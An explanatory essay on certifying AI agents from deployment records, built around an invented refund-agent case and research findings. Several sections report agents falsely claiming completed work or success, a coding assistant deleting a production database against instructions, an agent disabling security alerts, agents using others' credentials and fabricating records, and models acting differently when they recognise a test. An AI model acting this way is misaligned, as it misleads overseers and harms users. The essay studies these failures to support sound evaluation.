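# Certifying an AI agent's competence from its deployment record

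## What a certificate of competence claims

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) works towards a goal over several steps, operates other software, and changes something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. Companies now use agents to handle customers' requests and write code. Anyone who delegates such work wants to know whether the agent is good at it. Employers usually judge human workers by their diplomas, their references and a few months of observation, but the practice for judging agents is much less settled. One option is a certificate, which is a signed statement, based on evidence, that the agent succeeds often enough at a particular kind of work.

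There is no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, describes the existing definitions as nebulous and does not choose one. It included a product only if the product showed autonomy, pursued complex goals, acted on its environment and handled a range of tasks. Some of these criteria had practical tests. For example, a product needed write access to a computer and had to make at least three software calls on its own. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a US government programme, describes agents only as capable of autonomous actions.

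Certification depends on what counts as part of the agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong action follows, although no single component appears to have failed. A certificate for the language model alone would not cover this failure. For certification, an agent is therefore a language model together with its instructions, tools, software and permissions, acting on tasks over several steps. There is little published evidence about whole agents. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they examined.

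### A refund agent and its twelve weeks

The following case and its numbers are invented. Over twelve weeks, a retailer assigned an agent 2,000 refund requests, of which 1,600 were simple (one item, one payment, ordinary terms) and 400 were complex (several payments, a voucher, or an exception to the terms). The agent reported 1,900 as completed and passed the other 100 to staff instead of completing them. Such tasks are called hand-offs. The retailer then randomly selected 200 reported completions of simple requests and 200 of complex ones, and compared them with its payment records.

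| | Simple | Complex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests assigned | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Reported as completed | 1,580 | 320 | 1,900 |
| Handed to staff | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Reported completions checked | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Correct among those checked | 194 | 160 | 354 |

### Competence as a probability

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of an international standard on certifying people, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". (The draft's new rules on AI govern how certification bodies use it, not the certification of AI agents.) We can inspect an agent's knowledge and skills only through what it does, so it is simpler to define its competence by results alone, as the probability that it meets a stated success condition on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. A success condition is a rule, written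 before the work starts, for deciding from the state of the world whether a task succeeded. For the refund agent, the rule might be that payment records show exactly one payment of the sum owed under the retailer's terms, made to the customer who was owed it.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for qualifying agents for use in companies, defines reliability in nearly the same way, as the expected success rate over the whole population of cases a workflow produces. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim has meaning only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers) and documented evidence.

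The statement "this agent is competent" leaves all of this out, and each omission can hide a large difference. Among the refund agent's checked completions, 97% of the simple ones and 80% of the complex ones were correct, so a combined rate would depend on the mix the checker drew. The agent might also do worse after the retailer changes its payment provider. If the success condition required only that some refund reached the customer, the agent's success rate could rise without any change in its behaviour.

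People disagree about what belongs in a success condition. Chatrath and colleagues let each workflow add requirements for how the agent works, such as following a policy or citing evidence. Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if the agent reached it by an unsound route. Payment records cannot show whether the route was sound, so a certifier who judges success by the state of the world makes a narrower claim than theirs, but one that is easier to check.

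Even a well-specified probability leaves out much that a manager would want to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same recognisable tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. The difference affects staffing. Chatrath and colleagues compared two systems on clinical audits, one right 72.8% of the time on its own and the other 72.5%. To bring the results up to 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. In their view, 80% accuracy does not by itself determine whether an agent is ready for use, because much depends on whether anyone can identify the 20% it gets wrong.

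### Competence, good intentions and safety

Competence is also only one part of trustworthiness. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for agents that produce and curate knowledge: demonstrable competence, reasoning that others can test and refute, and behaviour that matches virtues such as honesty and humility about their limits. An agent can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it might calculate every voucher correctly but behave differently once nobody is checking. A success rate on refunds is evidence of how well the agent calculates them, but it doesn't support general conclusions about what the agent would do with other tasks or wider powers.

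Competence overlaps more with safety than with good intentions. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for limits on how bad the consequences of a failure can be, and set aside whether an agent's values match those of its users. They keep their safety score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still average well. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. A certifier can include some safety rules in the success condition, such as a rule that no refund exceeds an authorised limit, but the certificate then covers only those rules. If the refund agent once exposed a file of customers' card details while paying every refund correctly, its success rate on refunds would not change.

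### What the issuer commits to

The formal vocabulary comes from conformity assessment, which deals with showing that products, services or people meet stated requirements. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines attestation as issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, that the requirements have been shown to be met. It adds that such a statement gives assurance but is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

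A certificate of competence for an agent is a statement of this sort by an identified party, and it gives a scope, a threshold, a level of confidence and an expiry date. For the refund agent it might run: "The retailer's auditors state, with 95% confidence, that this version of the agent correctly completes at least 90% of the simple refund requests assigned to it in the web shop. Valid for six months, or until the agent or its tools change." (The wording is invented, like the case, and whether the twelve weeks of data support it is a separate matter.)

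Readers who know who issued a certificate can see what stake the issuer has in it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a first-party assessment as one by whoever provides the thing assessed, a second-party assessment as one by someone with an interest in using it, and a third-party assessment as one by someone independent of the provider who has no such interest. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page by a former international accreditation body, explains that, strictly speaking, only a third party certifies. If the retailer bought its agent from a software company and was the only one to vouch for it, that would be a second-party attestation, for which the standards have no special name. Using "certificate" in its looser everyday sense does little harm as long as readers can see who signed. But someone does have to answer for the certificate, and under the ISO/IEC draft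 on certifying persons, the certification body may not delegate its decision.

A certificate's scope identifies the work it covers. For a person, that draft defines scope as the particular jobs or functions the person can perform competently. For products and services, *Scope of certification*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), also requires the scope to identify the scheme and the dated standard used to judge the product. The refund agent's certificate would likewise need to identify the versions of the agent and the refund terms.

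The threshold is the success rate that the agent must reach. The confidence level describes the issuer's procedure. If an agent's true success rate is below the threshold, a sound procedure with 95% confidence would certify it at most one time in twenty.

The certificate has an expiry date because its evidence comes from past work, while its reader wants to know about future work. In the 2020 ISO/IEC vocabulary, verification confirms a claim about past events, and validation confirms a claim about an intended future use. A check of last quarter's refunds is verification, and anyone who relies on the certificate next quarter is assuming that the same rate will hold. An expiry date alone may act too late as a safeguard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that outside bodies certify how independently an agent operates, and a change to the agent or its working environment can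 invalidate such a certificate before any expiry date.

### Three kinds of evidence

A certifier can draw on what the agent reports, on how it does in a test, or on what came of its real work.

Self-report covers anything an agent produces about its own work or ability, including explanations, confidence estimates and claims of completion. The refund agent reported 1,900 of its 2,000 assigned requests as completed, which is 95%. That figure doesn't draw on any payment record, so it would be the same if all 1,900 refunds had gone to the wrong account. Self-reports vary widely in accuracy. In *CURA* (2026), claims of completion were right 80.7% of the time for one agent and 44.9% for another, and in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model predicted 77% success where the actual rate was 22%. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving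 Agents* (2026) rightly also classes a test score as self-report when the agent wrote or maintained the tests, and compares it with an evaluation that the agent cannot see.

Test-based certification relies on test evidence, which comes from tasks that an examiner chooses. In their clinical audits, for example, Chatrath and colleagues gave 16 agent systems 750 cases and scored the verdicts against reference answers. Each case contained a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) turns a test into something close to a certificate. The examiner puts the same question to a system several times, perhaps ten, and ranks the answers by how often they recur. A person then confirms or rejects the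 most frequent answer, and the results over many questions yield a stated reliability level, which is lower for weaker agents.

A deployment record contains the outcomes of all the tasks people assigned to the agent in real use, including failures, refusals and hand-offs. The refund agent's 2,000 requests would form such a record once someone had established their outcomes. This requires an outcome check, which compares the result with the success condition without using the agent's own report. The retailer checked 400 of the requests this way, using payment records. Outcome-based certification is certification from a deployment record with checked outcomes.

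Incident reports cannot replace a deployment record. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The case shows that such failures happen, but calculating their rate would also require knowing how many customers asked and received a correct answer. Pan and colleagues therefore use such incidents to classify causes, not to compute rates.

### Why the observed rate is not the true one

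Suppose the retailer had checked ten complex refunds instead of 200 and found all ten correct. An agent that gets four in five right will get all ten right about once in nine tries, so the result would be encouraging but prove little. The ten requests may happen to be easy, and the agent, whose behaviour varies from run to run, may also happen to do well on them. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026 to introduce a statistical guide to AI evaluation, describes two test tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models tended to get the same result each time they answered the same question. On questions about logical validity, their results varied more between attempts at the same question and less between questions.

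The same publication distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The distinction also applies to a deployment record. If the retailer checked all 320 complex refunds that the agent reported as completed, it would know exactly how many were correct. It still would not know the agent's competence at complex refunds, because the 320 are only some of the requests customers might have made, and the agent might have handled any of them differently on another day.

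Adding more cases reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when the record leaves out hard requests or a check lets bad refunds through. That bias is the same size at 200 cases as at 20,000, and the larger sample makes the wrong result look more certain.

The certifier sees only the observed rate, so it can make two kinds of mistake. If the threshold is 90%, an agent with a true rate of 85% may have a lucky twelve weeks and be wrongly certified, while an agent with a true rate of 93% may have an unlucky twelve weeks and be wrongly refused. A wrongful certificate harms the customers whose refunds are wrong, and a wrongful refusal leaves the retailer paying wages for work the agent could have done. Requiring a higher observed rate makes wrongful certificates rarer but wrongful refusals more common, and only more or better evidence reduces both. A refusal also establishes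 less than a certificate, because failing to show that the rate is at least 90% does not show that it is lower.

Before the retailer could certify its refund agent, it would need to determine how wrong the agent's own account can be, and whether a test or the record of real work is the better basis for this job. It would then define what counts as a task and as a success, and find a way to check outcomes without relying on the agent. It would also need to decide how many checked outcomes are enough, and consider failures too rare or too serious for a success rate to capture. It could then judge whether last quarter's record still describes the agent now in use, write the certificate, and decide what further permissions the agent may have. Finally, it would need to decide whether a good record is reason enough to trust an agent when nobody can explain how it gets its results.

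## Why the agent's own account is not enough

In the invented refund case, the retailer compared 400 of the agent's reported completions with its payment records and found 46 wrong, six on simple requests and 40 on complex ones. The agent had reported all 400 in the same way. Checking costs money, so a certifier would like to know whether real agents' reports are accurate enough to use unchecked, or at least wrong by a predictable amount. Researchers have studied this for agents' forecasts of success, their claims to have finished a task, and their explanations of how they reached a result.

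### Forecasts of success

If the agent's forecasts were reliable, the retailer could ask it how often it would succeed instead of waiting twelve weeks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested forecasts on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. For each of three models, one agent attempted the tasks and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's probability of success. The second agent could read the code but not the test results.

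| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | Ranking score before the work | Ranking score after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The score matters because a certifier could correct estimates that were all too high by the same amount, as long as the agent gave its successes higher estimates than its failures. These agents ranked a success above a failure only slightly more often than guessing would.

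All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before anyone had attempted them than after seeing the finished work, although with only 100 tasks none of the differences is statistically significant. One possible reason is that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. For a change to a web browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success beforehand was 45%, with a warning that the agent might not know the exact setting to use. The reviewing agent raised its estimate to 82% after seeing code that looked sensible, but the code failed. Forecasting early does not prevent overconfidence, since Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work averaged 99%.

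Estimates made during the work could instead become too low. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The estimate fell in successful and unsuccessful attempts alike, so a falling estimate would be a poor reason to stop an agent.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs had limited effect. All three models lowered their estimates, but GPT-5.2 Codex did so about equally for good and bad solutions. The other two lowered theirs more for bad solutions, though the differences were not significant. Asking several models for a forecast would not have helped much either. Before the work, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

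Newer models have since replaced all three, so the gap between forecast and result may be smaller now.

### Claims of completion

An agent that has finished a task doesn't have to forecast anything, only report what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this accurately. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five jobs that require an agent to review a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off. Every set was small enough for each model to take in at once. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to conceal anything.

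The researchers then compared the agent's report with a log of what it had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Across twelve models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading. This proportion ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and it was no lower for more capable models from the same company. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to helper agents, coverage improved, but between 83% and 100% of each model's incomplete reviews were still misleading.

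These false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

The rates probably overstate the problem for everyday work. The researchers designed the jobs to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used a language model to classify the reports. A false claim about reading files does not mean the task failed, since an agent can skip a file and still reach the right conclusion.

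In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They compared 435 work reports with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%) and three or more in 57. The 37% is not a failure rate, because it includes reports whose claims went beyond the agent's evidence but may have been true.

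In these examples, false claims often accompany real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the developer's request still showed conflicts. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version. A manager looking for signs of effort would have found plenty in both cases, despite the false reports.

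Users may not catch such errors. When a user challenged a claim and the agent backed down, Yang and colleagues found that sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only errors that someone noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate to them. The failures that users rated as more serious were also the ones they rated as harder to notice. In the same researchers' collection of Reddit complaints, agents reporting actions they had never taken made up 10.3% of 6,623 described failures. Because this is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents do this.

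The most useful number for certification is the share of failed tasks that an agent reports as successes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls these reports false successes and measures them in two simulated environments.

In AppWorld, agents use imitations of everyday apps for shopping, payments and music. Some of them write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, and a program separately tests whether they changed the right data. Of the 1,879 failed attempts with such an entry, agents had marked 1,425 (75.8%) as "success". The models were old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, but the figure also leaves out two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished.

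Advani studied newer models in the second environment, tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. False successes made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer can independently check what has changed, which may discourage or expose false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because there was only one such environment and it produced only 15 false successes. Across all three kinds of task, the share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

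A low rate in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested six browser agents on deliberately altered websites in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They found that 54% to 85% of the runs the agents declared finished had failed, although declaring a run finished is not always a claim of success. Having another language model read the transcript is not a safe substitute for checking the outcome, since confident language also misled Advani's model judges.

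### Explanations of how a result was reached

An explanation seems to offer more than a bare claim because a reader can check its steps for mistakes. If the refund agent explains that it deducted a voucher and paid the rest to the original card, staff can compare this with the refund terms. But the explanation supports the result only if its statements are true and describe what actually led the agent to its decision.

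Explanations can fail on the first count even when they sound expert. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 42 were faulty technical explanations. In 25 of these, the agent presented a cause that its evidence did not establish. One agent was investigating why an application played no sound. Its final report stated as fact a helper agent's suggestion that one component might not be receiving any audio, although no test had isolated that component. All 339 claims came from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had conceded, so the proportion does not show how often agents' explanations are wrong in general.

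The second kind of failure is harder to detect. Suppose the refund agent pays more readily when a customer mentions a lawyer, but always justifies its decision by citing the refund terms. Every sentence of the explanation could be true, and a reader would still not learn why the agent paid this customer and refused another. Someone would have to submit the same request with and without the mention of a lawyer and see whether the decision changed. Smyth and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) for evidence that models' explanations can omit what drove their answers.

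Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent checks its work. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it acts or answers, had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service tests. Its reasoning in those cases averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models. Advani inspected the reasoning and found arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had. This is one model on one benchmark, but it shows why a certifier shouldn't give credit for the length or apparent care of an agent's reasoning.

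The agent's explanations can help someone repair a fault or find a misunderstanding about the refund terms. But as evidence of competence, they have the same weakness as claims of completion. The agent can produce a convincing explanation whether or not the refund was correct.

### How much a report of success is worth

Despite these results, an agent's report of success may still be useful evidence. How much it should change our minds depends on how often the agent makes the same report after failing.

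Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 refunds right and reports all 800 as successes. If it also reports 75.8% of its 200 failures as successes, as in AppWorld, about 152 of its 952 reported successes are false, so a reported success is correct 84% of the time. If it reports only 3% of its failures as successes, as in the telecom tasks, six of its 806 reported successes are false, and a reported success is correct 99% of the time.

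The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability of success before we see the report, and *q* the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If the agent reports all its successes, then

probability of success after a report of success = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

A report of success is 1/*q* times as likely after a success as after a failure. This likelihood ratio is about 1.3 for the AppWorld rate and 33 for the telecom rate, so the same report is strong evidence of success in telecom but almost no evidence in AppWorld.

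Even the 99% may be too high. Advani classified the customer-service agents' closing messages by searching for typical phrases, and the messages in 18% of the telecom failures were ambiguous. If a manager read all of those messages as claims of success, *q* would be 21% and the probability after a report would be about 95%.

The same problem affects the refund agent's reported completion rate of 95%. If the agent reported 3% of the requests it failed to complete correctly as successes, its true success rate would be just under 95%. If it misreported those requests at the AppWorld rate, its true success rate would be 79%, and if it misreported 90% of them, 50%. The retailer would receive the same summary in all three cases and could not tell them apart even with twelve more weeks of reports.

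A certifier therefore needs to know *q*, but cannot take it from the published studies for a new agent in a new job, because the values in those studies vary too much between models and settings. The only way to find *q* is to check what happened in a sample of the agent's own cases. But a proper sample already gives the certifier a direct estimate of how often the agent succeeds, so the reports are no longer needed for that purpose. This seems to me the decisive objection to certifying from self-reports, and it would hold even if most agents were honest.

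An evaluator cannot safely check outcomes once, calculate *q*, and rely on reports from then on, because *q* can change with the agent. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training may reward reports that look successful, because an evaluator who sees only the report may prefer one that admits no gaps. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained against the problem by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. If companies could win certificates by having their agents claim more completions, they would have another reason to train agents to make such claims.

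### What self-reports are good for

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *CodeActionBench*. Agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as grasping, stacking and handing over objects, and each agent tried every task three times. The agent was supposed to end each attempt by stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden program then assessed the attempt from the simulation, and the agent never saw the result.

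OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the comparison, ended 68 of its 75 attempts with a correct statement about the outcome. It failed 20 times. It admitted the failure in 14 of those cases, falsely claimed success in three, and reached a limit on time or actions before making any statement in the other three. Claude Opus 5 made a correct statement in 50 of 75 attempts with the researchers' own control software, and in 42 with Anthropic's Claude Code. Part of the difference between the two models comes from missing statements, because Claude Opus 5 reached a limit more often.

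The next table compares these counts with those implied by Advani's figures for AppWorld.

| Setting | Reported successes | Of these, real | Reported failures | Of these, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, older models | 2,014 | 589 (29%) | 454 | 454 (100%) |
| Robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 54 (95%) | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5, researchers' software | 49 | 36 (73%) | 14 | 14 (100%) |
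| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 30 (73%) | 13 | 12 (92%) |

Agents' reports of success range from nearly useless to quite good. In AppWorld, a report of success raised the probability of real success only from 24% to 29%. For GPT-6 Astra, it raised the probability from 73% to 95%, but that result comes from simulated robots with one fixed starting scene per task, and we know it only because Lyu and colleagues checked the reports.

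Admissions of failure are more dependable than claims of success. In the robot tasks, 40 of 42 admissions were correct. The agents in these experiments often claimed successes they had not achieved, but almost never reported a failure after succeeding. An admission is therefore strong evidence of failure, even from an agent whose claims of success are unreliable. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence of success, because agents can leave many failures unreported. Claude Opus 5 admitted only 14 of its 38 failures with one set of software and 12 of 41 with the other.

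Hand-offs can be informative in a similar way. Based on the retailer's sample, the refund agent correctly completed about 256 of the 400 complex requests, or 64%. It passed 80 requests to staff and reported the other 320 as completed, so about 80% of its reported completions were correct. If it had reported all 400 as completed with the same 256 correct, the retailer could not have used its reports to tell which refunds to trust.

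A certifier can make an agent's forecasts more useful by comparing past forecasts with outcomes and adjusting new ones to match. If tasks forecast at 90% succeeded only 40% of the time, a new forecast of 90% becomes 40%. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports that this adjustment reduced the average gap between forecast and result for GPT-5.2 Codex from 42 percentage points to one. But the adjustment could not make the model better at telling good solutions from bad ones. Its ranking score was 0.58, so the adjusted forecasts mostly reflected its average success rate, which the researchers already had to know to make the adjustment.

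The retailer should still read its agent's reports. It can send every failure the agent admits straight to staff. If the agent gives a payment reference, a checker can use it to find the record faster. The retailer may also choose to inspect first the refunds that the agent forecast were least likely to succeed, as long as it estimates the success rate from a separate random sample. It can also publish how often the agent's claims were wrong, which would help a manager decide how closely to supervise the agent. But it should count a refund as a success only if its payment records show that the refund succeeded.

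## Choosing between tests and a deployment record

If the retailer sets aside its refund agent's own reports, it can either test the agent or check the results of its real work. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of the two methods follow from the fact that an examiner chooses the tasks in a test but not in real work.

### The case for testing

A test can expose a bad agent before any customer loses money. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent ran in shadow mode, processing cases without its decisions taking effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation then flagged a misconfigured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. In real use, the bank, not the agent's supplier, would have been liable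 for the missed matches.

An examiner can also give every agent the same tasks. Deployment records differ in how many hard cases they contain, so an agent that mostly handled simple refund requests may look better than a more competent one that handled complex requests. The examiner also knows the right answers beforehand, while the retailer had to look up 400 payments to check its agent's work.

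Finally, a test can include situations that rarely occur. Suppose the refund terms change after the agent has read them but before it pays. This might not happen once in 2,000 requests, but an examiner can make it happen. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a simulated clinic-booking site, which changed an appointment's location after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the site gave it no further information, in two of 16 when the site reminded it to check the original page, and in 15 of 16 when the site showed the new location just before the agent confirmed the booking. A retailer could learn from such a test that it should display the current terms at the moment of payment, without waiting for the mistake to happen.

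### The case for a deployment record

A deployment record for refund work consists of real refunds, which are what the certificate covers, so nobody has to argue that the tasks resemble the job. Developers also can't train the agent on next month's requests, because customers haven't made them yet.

Real work also produces failures that an examiner is unlikely to think of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to include notifications from the company's monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts. For the refund agent, an unexpected failure might be a bank rejecting a correct payment three days later. The record would include that case if someone checked after the rejection.

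Testers can search for unexpected failures too. OpenAI gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave, and lets them alter the task after each attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. This method widens the range of a test considerably, but it doesn't show how often customers would encounter the failures it finds.

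### Flawed questions and leaked answers

A test's answer key can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and automated tests that the agent can't see check whether its own fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

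OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The tests for 35.5% required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features that the description had left out.

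The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it covered (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed.

The answers had also leaked, because the problems and their repairs are public and can end up in developers' training data. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original repairs exactly, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of another from its ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a setting that was missing from the description, and GPT-5.2 supplied it from the software's release notes, seen in training. Overly strict tests lower a score and leaked answers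 raise it, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would let incomplete work pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

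OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, but others have found problems with them too. The independent audit *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

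These flaws also affect the forecasting experiment described earlier, which used SWE-bench Pro, so some of the agents' "failures" may have been correct solutions. Even if the agents had actually solved every broken task, their success rates would have risen by about 30 percentage points, which is less than the smallest gap between forecast and result, 34 points.

A retailer can avoid leaks by writing its own test and keeping it private, but it still has to check both the test and its results. Before any agent runs, Kadu and colleagues confirm that each planned change occurs at the right moment, that a simple script can complete the task, and that the scoring separates correct from incorrect behaviour. They also check the scoring afterwards. Their system caught 25 of 39 deliberately corrupted records from an outside source, while simpler checks of the logs caught four.

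### Agents that recognise a test

Language models can often tell that they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that this awareness had already affected the results of some tests of whether models behave as intended.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a newer OpenAI comparison in which six models respected warnings less well in a test than in similar real sessions with a coding tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that models behave better in tests than in real use. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

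The models may have done worse because they misjudged the test's purpose. Those that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that took it as a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and the comparison covered only six models. But OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to rank the models even though it gave the wrong success rates.

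Other evidence fits the original worry better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, though, an agent could pass a test it recognizes as one and then take shortcuts in deployment.

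It is still unclear how much test recognition generally matters. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the change in behaviour, both of which a reader would need to correct the results. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

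Even measurements of how well models recognize tests are unreliable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' ranking could change depending on which model had produced the real-use transcripts.

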